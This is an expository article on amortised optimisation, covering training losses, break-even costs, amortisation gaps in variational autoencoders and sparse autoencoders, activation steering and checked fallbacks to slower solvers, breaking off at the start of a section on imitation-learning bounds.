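# Amortised optimisation: training a network to give the result of a costly per-input procedure

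## What it means to amortise an optimisation

Amortised optimisation methods train a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to predict the solutions of an optimisation problem that comes up many times with different inputs. The usual approach to such a problem, per-input optimisation, searches for the best answer from scratch for each input. An amortised method instead has one long training run, after which each answer takes a single pass through the network. In accounting, amortising a cost means spreading it over many periods or uses. The word entered machine learning through variational inference, a branch of statistics that fits approximate probability distributions to data.

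*Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the example of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite, which takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day. Methods without amortisation need a new round of optimisation or simulation for every measurement, while a trained network needs only one pass. Researchers have tried the same approach on game search, on language models that need long prompts or many samples to do well, and more recently on activation steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs.

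### The problem and the predictor

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the recurring problem as

y⋆(x) ∈ argmin over y of f(y; x)

The input is x, a candidate answer is y, and the objective f measures how bad y is as an answer to x. The solution y⋆(x) is the y with the lowest f. In one of Amos's examples, a simulated humanoid robot, x is 45 numbers describing the positions and velocities of the body, y is the 17 torques to apply to the joints, and f is minus an estimate of how well the robot will do if it applies them. Solving this from scratch means running a gradient method over the torques at every state the robot reaches. A trained network outputs the torques directly, about 1,000 times faster in Amos's timing.

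The network is a function ŷ(x) with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Training also needs inputs, and the training distribution p(x) specifies which inputs occur and how often. Amos includes p(x) in the definition of an amortised method, alongside the objective, the predictor and the training loss. It belongs in the definition because the same weights are used for every input. Unless the network can fit all inputs perfectly, training trades accuracy on some for accuracy on others, and rare inputs have little influence on the result.

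### Two ways to train it

Regression is the more obvious way. Someone solves a large number of problems with a conventional solver, and training then pulls the network's predictions towards those solutions by minimising the average squared distance

E‖y⋆(x) − ŷ(x)‖²

where E means the average over inputs drawn from p(x). The alternative skips the solved examples and minimises the objective itself at the network's own predictions:

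E f(ŷ(x); x)

For each input, the gradient of f shows which way the prediction should move, and the chain rule converts that into a change in the weights. This updates weights that all inputs share, whereas ordinary gradient descent would use the same gradient to update a single answer directly.

Amos's tutorial lists what each loss is good for. Regression does not evaluate f or its gradient during training, which helps when f involves a slow simulation, and the solved examples carry global information about where the best answer lies. But those examples may take a lot of computation to produce, and the squared distance ignores how much an error matters. If f = 100y₁² + y₂², missing the minimum by 0.1 in the first coordinate raises f a hundred times as much as the same miss in the second, yet the regression loss penalises both equally. The objective loss accounts for this difference and needs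 no solved examples, but it usually needs gradients of f, and training can get stuck in a local optimum.

Regression also fails when a problem has several equally good answers. Take f(y; x) = (y² − x)² at x = 4, where y = 2 and y = −2 both minimise f. If the solver returned each of them half the time on similar inputs, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error would be 0, where f is 16, its highest value between the two solutions. A network trained on f itself would converge to one of them.

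Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Thrills*, call the two approaches supervised and self-supervised, and describe needing solved examples as a chicken-and-egg problem, because one has to solve the task many times in order to avoid solving it. They propose starting with regression on a few bad solutions and then switching to the objective. They tried this on a synthetic problem with 100 variables and 100 constraints, using a network called FSNet, which follows its first guess with repair steps that enforce the constraints. Training on the objective alone gave an average objective of −0.73 (lower is better). Adding a first stage of regression on 800 solutions, each from a solver stopped after half a second, brought it to −3.28. Using random "solutions" in the first stage gave 1.46, which is worse than having no first stage. So the labels can be crude, provided they put the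 network in roughly the right region before training switches to the objective.

### Fully and semi-amortised methods

A fully amortised method never consults f once training is over. The input goes in, the answer comes out, and that is all. A semi-amortised method uses the network's prediction as a starting point and then improves it with some optimisation on the input itself. In the simplest version it takes K gradient steps,

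yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − η ∇f(yₜ₋₁; x)

with step size η, starting from y₀ = ŷ(x). Setting K = 0 gives back the fully amortised method, as Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, point out. Usage varies a little here. Amos distinguishes models trained through the refinement steps, so that the network learns to make guesses that the steps can improve, from a network trained by itself and handed to a solver as a "warm start". Training through the steps tends to give better starting points and costs more, because it needs second derivatives of f. The term semi-amortised often covers both.

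Pan and colleagues analyse theoretically how many gradient steps are worth keeping at the moment of use, in a simplified case where the predictor is a table of solved problems and returns the solution of the one nearest to the new input. For well-behaved (strongly convex) objectives, the number of table entries that guarantees an error below ε is at most of order (ρᴷ/ε)ᵈ. K is the number of gradient steps, d is the number of parameters that vary between problems, and ρ, which is below 1, reflects how quickly the steps converge. With d = 5 and ρ = ½, one extra step cuts the bound by a factor of 32, and halving the permitted error raises it by the same factor. A neural network may generalise much better than a lookup table, so these numbers do not carry over directly, but the exponent d suggests why accuracy is harder to reach by prediction alone when inputs vary in many ways.

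In experiments on at least some problems, trained networks also do better when they keep iterating. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) compared a fully amortised network with learned iterative methods. The iterative methods reached average objectives between 23.84 and 24.43 at their best settings, and the one-shot network did substantially worse. In Amos's experience, full amortisation works best when the solution changes predictably with the input and has at most some thousands of dimensions, and when the training distribution is fairly narrow.

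### When the training pays for itself

Suppose training costs C, a conventional solve costs s and a prediction costs p, all in the same unit. After N uses the conventional route has cost Ns and the amortised route C + Np. The amortised route is cheaper once

N > C / (s − p)

and if p is as large as s it never is. With 10 hours of training (36,000 seconds), 2 seconds to solve and 0.001 seconds to predict, break-even comes at 36,000 / 1.999, or about 18,000 uses. A satellite with a million measurements a day would get there in under half an hour. A laboratory with fifty problems a week would need about seven years.

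Making the network faster barely changes the break-even point. Reducing prediction time to 0.0005 seconds moves it by about five uses, because the network was already saving nearly the whole 2 seconds. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on this by adding the time needed to produce the solved examples to C. If each example takes at least one conventional solve, the network cannot break even until people have used it more times than there were training examples. In the example above, 10,000 solved examples at 2 seconds each would push break-even from 18,000 to 28,000 uses.

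A well-known network for fluid-flow equations answers a query in 0.005 seconds, 440 times faster than the conventional solver, which takes 2.2 seconds. Generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. Its developers demonstrated it on an application that needed 30,000 queries, which would take the solver a little over 18 hours. With the network, the total was about 12 hours, including data generation and training, so the end-to-end speedup was 1.5 times.

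The break-even point also depends on which solver the network is compared with. Huang and colleagues timed both on Darcy flow, a standard equation for fluid seeping through porous material, and let the conventional solver use the coarsest grid that matched the network's accuracy. No network with an error below 1% broke even before 31,000 queries. On the finest grid, networks trained on 500 examples or fewer never broke even, because a query took 9.5 milliseconds and the conventional solver reached the same accuracy on a coarser grid in 8.9.

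Nguyen and colleagues give timings for their synthetic problem that allow the same calculation. Their solver took 28,118 seconds to label 7,000 problems, and training a network on the labels took another 190 seconds. On 2,000 new problems the solver took 8,034 seconds and the network 0.95 seconds, a saving of about 4 seconds per problem, so the network breaks even after roughly 7,050 problems, just above the number of labels. But its answers broke the constraints badly, so this figure is of little use to someone who needs valid answers. Training FSNet without labels took 990 seconds, and it then took about 0.04 seconds per problem, so it breaks even after around 250 problems. Its answers met the constraints almost exactly, but their average objective was worse than the solver's.

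The saving per use also depends on how hard the problems are for a conventional solver. In *EnerGNN*, Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou (2026) report a 17.4-fold speedup in planning a supply chain for cell therapies, with solutions on average within 0.05% of the best known. The paper's auction problems are comparatively easy for modern solvers, so they were used mainly to test things other than speed. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) tested learned starting points for an iterative solver. Only 5 of the 30 combinations of problem and starting-point type had a break-even point, and one of these needed 15,278 queries to reach it. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies the same formula to language models, to work out when the savings from cheaper runs of an AI agent cover the cost of collecting demonstrations from a more expensive model.

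### A small example, inside and outside the training distribution

Cost is half of the matter and accuracy is the other half. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows how the accuracy depends on p(x). Let

f(y; x) = ½(y − x²)²

so that the right answer is y⋆(x) = x². Draw x uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the predictor be a straight line, ŷ(x) = ax + b. No straight line can match a parabola, which makes the line a stand-in for any network with too little capacity for its task. Because f is half the squared distance to the answer, the regression and objective losses agree here and lead to the same line.

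Least squares gives the slope as the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so a = 1. The line must also pass through the averages, 1/2 for x and 1/3 for x², so b = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The best predictor is therefore

ŷ(x) = x − 1/6

with a mean squared error of 1/180, or a typical error of about 0.07. The error is never more than 1/6 anywhere in the range. The average of f is 1/360, against 0 for the true solution. The name for this shortfall is the amortisation gap: how much worse the predicted answer is than the best answer of the same form found by optimising on that input.

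At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the right answer is 4. The squared error is 4.69, which is 845 times the average inside the training distribution. Training did not penalise this error because no input above 1 contributed to the loss. Measuring a low average error on inputs like the training ones would not reveal it either.

Training on a wider range improves the prediction at x = 2 but increases the average error on the original range from 0 to 1. With x uniform between 0 and 2, the best line becomes 2x − 2/3, which predicts 3.33 at x = 2. Its mean squared error on the original range is 16/180, sixteen times what it was. A more flexible predictor would avoid this trade-off (a quadratic would fit perfectly everywhere), but a predictor of fixed capacity loses accuracy when it has to cover a wider range.

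Some further optimisation at the moment of use removes much of this error. A gradient step of size ½ on f halves the error, so ten steps bring the prediction at x = 2 to within about 0.002 of the answer. Inside the training range, the line's typical error is a sixth of the error from starting at y = 0, so starting from the line's prediction saves about 2.6 steps there, compared with less than one at x = 2.

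Amos suggests checking the network's predictions and passing the bad ones to a slower solver, since checking a prediction often takes far less computation than finding the answer. In this case, the check would reveal the error at x = 2, because the gradient of f at the prediction is −2.17 and would be 0 at a solution. This safeguard requires an objective that the system can evaluate when it is in use, which is often missing with language models.

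### Language models, weights and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of them, which stay fixed while it is in use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on new data or towards a new goal. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and memory because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the addition is a product BA, where B might have 16 columns and A 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

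Training one model to imitate another, which researchers call distillation, requires a measure of how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The usual choice is the KL divergence, which is the loss in distillation as squared distance is in regression. If the teacher gives token i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree. Swapping the teacher and student can change its value. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the student gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37, but with the roles swapped it is 0.51.

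Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activations. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the representation that passes from one layer to the next. Each layer takes this vector as input, adds to it and outputs the result, so a change at a middle layer affects everything that later layers compute.

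Activation steering makes such a change on purpose. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the vector h at some layer becomes

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The weights stay as they were. The most common recipe for v takes two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and subtracts the average activation of the second set from that of the first. If the examples come in matched pairs, this equals the average of the differences within pairs, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Averaging matters because a single example's activations also reflect its topic, length and wording. Over many examples such variation tends to wash out, according to *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), and what remains is mostly the direction that separates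 the two sets. In two dimensions, if the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then v = (2, 0) and the shared coordinate drops out.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) has a typical set-up. Its vector v is the average activation on items where a model's response derailed minus the average on the other items, scaled to length 1. During generation, the experimenters added αv at layer 40 at every token position, and used a run with α = 0 as the control.

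### In what sense steering is a per-input procedure

Steering with a fixed vector v and a fixed strength α involves no search at the moment of use. Someone chose both beforehand, and v often came from subtracting two averages rather than from minimising anything. This kind of steering is a per-input procedure only in the weak sense that it must be applied to every input. The intervention has to be present on every forward pass (each run of the network that produces a next token), or the behaviour reverts.

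Other forms of steering come closer to the formal definition. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several reports that steering is very sensitive to its strength, α, and that using one strength for all inputs often gives poor results, so users have to search for a good value. *IDEEA* (2026) chooses the steering direction anew each time. It clusters stored activations, and one variant steers along the direction of the cluster nearest to the current activation. *GAPS* (2026) decides at each generation step whether to steer each dimension of the activation. These methods make a new choice for each input, but usually by a quick rule and seldom by running an optimiser to convergence.

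Adding a fixed steering vector takes almost no compute, so s − p is close to zero and, by the break-even formula, saving compute is no reason to train the effect into the weights. There could be another reason, such as running the model without special software to intervene in its layers. Training can save computation when each input needs its own search for a steering strength or direction. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), which trains part of a model to reproduce the effect of steering, presents the method as amortised optimisation in the full sense, treating steering as a problem that would otherwise have to be solved again for every query.

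## Inference networks in place of per-item fitting, and the accuracy they lose

Researchers have been training networks to replace per-item searches for at least thirty years. In 1995 Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the Helmholtz machine, in which one network generates data from hidden causes and another guesses the causes from the data in a single pass. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced LISTA, a network that approximates an iterative algorithm for sparse coding, the task of describing an input with a few elements of a large dictionary. Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman argued in 2014 that people amortise too, by storing and reusing earlier inferences. In their account, people answer a complex question about probabilities faster if they have just answered a simpler question that forms part of it. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019)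 credits Gershman and Goodman with amortisation, which it describes as recasting a per-sample optimisation as regression.

### Variational autoencoders

The method that made amortised inference common is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published in 2014. A VAE is a model of how data, for example images, come about. It supposes that every image x has a hidden description z, a vector of a few dozen numbers that follows a simple distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. A network called the decoder takes z and outputs a probability p(x | z) for the image. Good training makes the images in the dataset probable, and the probability of an image is

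p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

If z could take only K values, this integral would be a sum of K terms, which a computer could add up, as Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*. When z is continuous and the decoder is a neural network, the integral generally has no usable formula. It is also the denominator in Bayes's rule, so the posterior p(z | x), which gives how probable each description is for a given image, generally can't be computed exactly either.

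Variational inference turns the problem into a search. It picks a family of simple distributions q(z; λ), for instance Gaussians whose means and variances make up λ, and looks for the λ that brings q closest to the posterior. Nobody can compute that distance directly, but an identity gets around this:

log p(x) = ELBO(λ; x) + KL(q(z; λ) ‖ p(z | x))

ELBO(λ; x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z; λ) ‖ p(z))

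The average in the second line is over descriptions z drawn from q. The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the image from those descriptions, and the second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from p(z). A program can estimate both terms. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x), hence the name evidence lower bound. Since log p(x) does not depend on λ, every increase in the ELBO reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount.

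The per-item approach gives every image its own λ. With a 50-dimensional z, that means 50 means and 50 variances per image, or 6 million numbers for the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These go out of date whenever the decoder changes, and each new image needs a new search. A VAE instead uses a second network, the encoder, to predict λ from x. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to raise the average ELBO, so it uses the objective itself, with f = −ELBO. Computing z as the mean plus the standard deviation times random noise lets gradients pass through the random choice of z.

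In one simple case the encoder can be perfect. Let z be a single number from a standard Gaussian, and let x be z plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior is then a Gaussian with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so an encoder that outputs those values gives the best λ for every input. If the trained encoder instead output a mean of 0.4x with the same variance, the mean would be off by 0.3 at x = 3, and the ELBO would be 0.09 nats below its best value. At x = 10 the mean would be off by 1 and the ELBO would be 1 nat below its best value. Nats are units of natural logarithm, so a difference of one nat in log p(x) is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

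Amos timed a trained encoder against 2,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method, on a batch of 1,024 MNIST images. The encoder took 0.4 milliseconds and Adam took 8 seconds. Amos puts the ratio at about 25,000 (the rounded times give 20,000). Adam started from scratch each time, and a solver with a decent starting point would presumably narrow the ratio. The speed matters most during training, because the decoder changes at every step and each step needs fresh values of λ. Over a million training steps, Adam would take three months and the encoder about seven minutes.

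### How much accuracy the encoder loses

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the shortfall of a VAE's bound into two parts. Write λ⋆ for the best λ for an image and λ̂ for the encoder's prediction. Then

log p(x) − ELBO(λ̂; x) = [log p(x) − ELBO(λ⋆; x)] + [ELBO(λ⋆; x) − ELBO(λ̂; x)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap. It remains even after a perfect search, because the true posterior is usually not a member of the chosen family. The second is the amortisation gap. To measure it, they ran Adam separately on each image until its ELBO stopped improving. They did this for 1,000 training images from MNIST, 1,000 from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 100 from a simplified CIFAR-10 (colour photographs with one bit per colour channel). They trained one model per dataset with a Gaussian q and another with a more flexible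 family. The results, in nats per image, were:

| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The encoder accounts for about half of the shortfall on MNIST. On the CIFAR images, it accounts for 72% with Gaussians and 96% with the flexible family. If anything, these figures are too low, because stopping the search for the best λ early would make that λ look worse than it is.

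The approximation gap is so small partly because the decoder adapts to the variational family. On MNIST, the best Gaussians lose only 1.43 nats under the decoder trained with Gaussians, but 24.6 nats under the decoder trained with the flexible family. Training had pushed the first model towards posteriors that a Gaussian can match. So the choice of inference method affects the trained model as well as the quality of the answers.

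A larger encoder reduces the amortisation gap, at least on the training images. With 500 hidden units per layer instead of 200, the gap for Gaussians fell from 1.34 to 1.11 on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the benefit of a flexible family of distributions can also come from the capacity it adds to the inference network. When Cremer and colleagues froze an MNIST decoder and trained new encoders with no hidden layers for it, the gap was 43.22 nats with Gaussians and about 13 with either of two flexible families.

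Cremer and colleagues compared the larger encoder with a flexible-family model on held-out Fashion-MNIST images. The two models gave these images similar probabilities, but the larger encoder's bound was much lower because the encoder had overfitted to the training images. The approximation gap was about the same on training and held-out images, which suggests that the drop came from the encoder's predictions failing to generalise.

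Besides too little capacity and overfitting, the model itself can cause the gap. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) gives a condition that a model must meet before any encoder can match per-item fitting. For some models, the gap remains however expressive the encoder is. In a time series, for example, the best λ for one moment may depend on the observations before and after it, so an encoder that sees only the current observation cannot predict it, even with a relatively large network. Showing the encoder more of the series can help, but for some models no extra input is enough.

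*Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces part of the amortisation gap, the accuracy lost by not fitting each input separately, to how the network combines its data. A neural process takes some measured points of an unknown function and predicts the rest of it, which saves fitting a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model of functions) to every new set of points. The usual design encodes each point and averages the encodings, but the average lacks some of the information that determines how uncertain the prediction should be. In the simplest one-dimensional case, the part of the gap that concerns the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of points. If the network also averages products of the encodings, it has the missing information, and this part of the gap shrinks as fast as 1/n². In experiments, the fitted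 rates were n^−0.81 with the plain average and n^−1.75 with the products added. Another error in the usual design does not shrink with more points.

### Refining the prediction, or restricting the encoder

The gap has two well-known remedies, which take opposite approaches. The first is semi-amortisation, which here means taking gradient steps on the ELBO, starting from the encoder's λ̂. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) is the standard reference.

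The variants differ in how they train the encoder. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2019) describes an early one that trains the encoder on its own unrefined guess and the decoder on the refined λ. The semi-amortised VAE trains both through the refinement steps, estimating the second derivatives by finite differences. Another variant uses a network to compute each update from the current λ and the gradient. All of them normally discard the intermediate values of λ. Shu and colleagues instead averaged over the whole sequence, and consistently got better models than from the last step alone.

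Refinement makes inference slower. In Amos's timing, one Adam step on the batch takes about 4 milliseconds, so twenty steps would take about 80 milliseconds. That is 200 times as long as the encoder alone but a hundredth as long as the full search.

The opposite remedy is to make the encoder less flexible, so that it generalises better. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, tried two methods. One is to cap the size of the encoder's weights. The other is to add random noise to the encoder's input during training. They prove that, with this noise and under simplifying assumptions, an encoder of unlimited capacity would output an average of the best answers for the training images, weighted towards the images closest to the input. More noise spreads the average over more images, so similar inputs get similar answers.

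They tested this on held-out images from three datasets with little training data. With noise in half of the training objective, the total gap (approximation plus amortisation) fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST, and from 28.90 to 23.40 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines. The models also improved by about half a nat on both datasets. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the gap grew slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, because the log-probability of the images improved by about 1 nat while the bound improved by only about 0.5, so a smaller gap does not always mean a better model.

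The choice of remedy depends on whether the user can refine the encoder's output for each new input. An overfitted encoder does little harm if the user has access to the objective and enough time to run the refinement steps. But if the answer has to come from a single pass, nothing corrects the encoder's errors on unfamiliar inputs, so restricting the encoder is more attractive.

Sometimes the network's answer is better than the result of per-item fitting. Amos describes a network that takes a collection of related protein sequences and predicts the parameters of a statistical model of the protein. The predicted parameters did better than parameters fitted to each collection separately. The proposed explanation is that each collection is limited, so fitting it exactly also fits its chance patterns, whereas a network trained on many proteins can share information between them. In such cases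 the optimum of the per-item objective is not quite the best answer, and an amortisation gap measured against it would overstate the loss in accuracy.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features in language models, meaning directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. A model seems to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. This is possible because only a few concepts are present in any one piece of text. Given a dictionary D whose columns are the feature directions, finding the features in an activation vector x is a sparse coding problem:

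minimise over s: ½‖x − Ds‖² + c‖s‖₁

The code s lists how strongly each feature is active. The second term adds up the absolute values of the entries of s and drives most of them to zero.

The traditional solver, ISTA, starts at s = 0 and repeats the update

sₜ₊₁ = shrink(Ax + Bsₜ)

where the matrices A and B come from the dictionary, and shrink moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero. LISTA runs the same update for a fixed number of steps, but learns the matrices and the amount of shrinkage from solved examples, so Amos classes it as semi-amortised. An SAE's encoder goes further. It computes ReLU(Ax + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this has the same form as a single ISTA step from s = 0. The dictionary is not given in advance either, and training learns it together with the encoder by reconstructing activations. *The Independence Prior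 of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes the connection formal by defining an SAE as amortised sparse inference. Its amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal code for every activation.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that an encoder made of one linear layer and a nonlinearity must have an amortisation gap above zero when features outnumber dimensions, two or more features can be active together, and a solver could recover the right code.

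An example with three features in a plane shows why an encoder can be less accurate than a solver. Let the feature directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ point 120° apart, with at most two features active at a time and no negative strengths. Any point in the plane lies in a sector between two neighbouring directions, so only one combination of features produces it, and a solver can find that combination. The encoder's output for feature 1 is ReLU(w·x + b). When features 1 and 2 are active, this output must not change with the strength of feature 2, so w has to be perpendicular to d₂. The case where features 1 and 3 are active likewise requires w to be perpendicular to d₃. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and with w = 0 the encoder cannot respond to feature 1, however much data it is trained on.

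O'Neill and colleagues then measured the loss of accuracy on synthetic data with 16 features, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They scored each method by how well its codes correlated with the true ones. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and refining the SAE's codes separately for each input scored highest. When every method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding with per-input optimisation scored more than 10% higher than the other methods.

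The results on a real language model are less clear-cut. For layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 500 features from each method, then had a second copy use each description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. Features from the encoder with a hidden layer were the easiest to describe, with a median score of 0.83 out of 1, against about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and a per-input solver. The researchers attribute the solver's result to poor tuning and leave open why the hidden layer helped so much.

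*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an encoder with a solver that uses the same dictionary. The solver picks a set of features and then fits their strengths by least squares. With a dictionary in which each feature uses only 7 coordinates of the activation, the two methods agreed on about 82% of the features. The solver's relative reconstruction error was 0.024 lower, but it was 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dense dictionary, where the solver has to pick features one at a time, it was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder. The paper uses the solver as an offline check and the encoder for everything else.

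In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens with unfamiliar inputs. They trained on synthetic data that included every feature but left out certain combinations, then tested on those combinations. For example, training might include features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The test was to predict from the code whether a particular feature was strongly active.

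A per-input solver given the true dictionary got about 97% right on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the task is solvable. SAE codes did no better than a linear classifier on the raw activations, and more training data did not change that. A classical method that learns its own dictionary and solves for each input did improve with more data. With 100 features, its correlation with the true features rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training samples.

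Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe this as an amortisation gap, but they measure the gap against the true code, whereas the usual comparison is with the best code for the same dictionary. To separate the encoder's errors from the dictionary's, they kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced the encoder with a per-input solver. Accuracy hardly improved, because the learned feature directions were substantially wrong, and even the best code in a wrong dictionary does not recover the right features. Training through a weak encoder may lead to a worse dictionary, much as the VAE decoders adapted to the family of q. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since the classical method also failed to learn good directions with 5,000 features.

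On real activations the differences are small. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the classical method averaged 95.8%, the SAE 94.6% and a classifier on raw activations 95.6%. The test text was similar to the training text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so the failure on new combinations has only been shown on synthetic data.

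### Checking the answer and falling back on a slow solver

The average gap is a poor guide to the error on any single input. One of Amos's conditions for amortising is that whatever uses the answers should be able to tolerate bad ones, at least early in training. A VAE's decoder, for example, can learn from a loose bound. Amortisation tends to work poorly where the application needs high accuracy, because trained predictors are rarely as accurate as standard algorithms. It also does little for a problem that no solver can handle even once. Amos suggests checking the predicted answers and falling back on a slow solver when they are bad, which can catch individual errors.

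Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) built such a system for estimating the parameters of statistical models in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*. A network trained on simulated datasets proposes 2,000 samples from the posterior. The first check, which uses only the input, computes how far the new dataset's summary statistics are from those of the training data. It accepts the network's samples unless this distance is larger than it is for 95% of the training datasets.

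Datasets that fail go to a correction step, which reweights each sample by the ratio of its true posterior density (up to a constant) to the density that the network gave it. If a few samples have enormous weights, the network has missed part of the posterior and reweighting cannot repair it. A statistic called Pareto k̂ measures this, and the system accepts values up to 0.7. Whatever is left goes to Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow sampling method with strong guarantees, which uses the network's samples as starting points. The counts on four problems were:

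| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at once | Accepted after reweighting | Solved by MCMC | Unsolved | Minutes | MCMC alone, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Binary outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

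The times include training the network. In the binary-outcomes problem, the test datasets came from the training distribution, and the first check flagged 4.8% of them, close to the 5% that its threshold implies. For the extreme-value problem, Li and colleagues drew the test data from a wider range than the training data, and the check flagged almost half. The speed-up was smallest there, at between five and six times. The fallback can take most of the time even when few inputs need it. In the human-decisions problem, 4.5% of the datasets reached MCMC and took 80% of the total time. The network still helped with these hard cases in two of the four problems, where its rejected samples made better starting points for MCMC than random ones.

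The first check is weaker than the other two. The network can still give a poor answer for a dataset that resembles the training data, and Li and colleagues say that a smaller distance from that data does not necessarily mean a better posterior. In their measurements, the samples accepted immediately were good for most datasets but less accurate than those from the later steps. The network's error has no known bound for inputs outside the range of the simulations.

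The second check also requires the program to calculate the probability of the data for given parameters, which many applications cannot do. Scientists often use amortised inference precisely because they have a simulator but no formula for this probability, so they cannot do the reweighting step. They can use substitutes, such as training a classifier to tell the network's samples from real ones, but these need more computation, and the classifier's result can depend heavily on how it was built. One diagnostic in *Amortized Variational Inference* is to keep optimising from the network's answer and see whether the objective improves. This requires a computable objective, and on a difficult landscape an improvement may take so many steps to appear that the test misses the problem.

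A simulator that does not match reality causes a different kind of error. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) weights the simulated training examples according to the observed dataset and derives a bound on the resulting amortisation gap. The weighting ties the network to that dataset, so the network can be reused less widely, which reduces the benefit of amortisation. Even with no amortisation gap, the network would only reproduce the posterior of the wrong simulator.

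SAEs have a similar limitation on real language models. Researchers can measure how well a code reconstructs an activation, but they don't know the true features, and the wrong features can also give a good reconstruction. In Amos's humanoid robot example, a neural network computes the objective. Amos warns that torques that maximise it may look deceptively good and then fail on the real system, so a high score is weak evidence that an action is good.

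## Search trained into policies, and the safety argument built on it

A policy, which is a function that picks an action for each situation, partly determines the situations it will meet later, whereas a VAE encoder's error on one image has no effect on which image comes next. If a policy learns by copying an expert, whether a human driver or a search algorithm, it trains on situations the expert got into. Its own mistakes then lead to situations the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely.

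### Labelling the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner π disagrees with the expert π⋆ with probability ε on the states that the expert visits. If errors had no consequences for later steps, they would add at most Tε to the total cost J. In general the guarantee is only

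J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε

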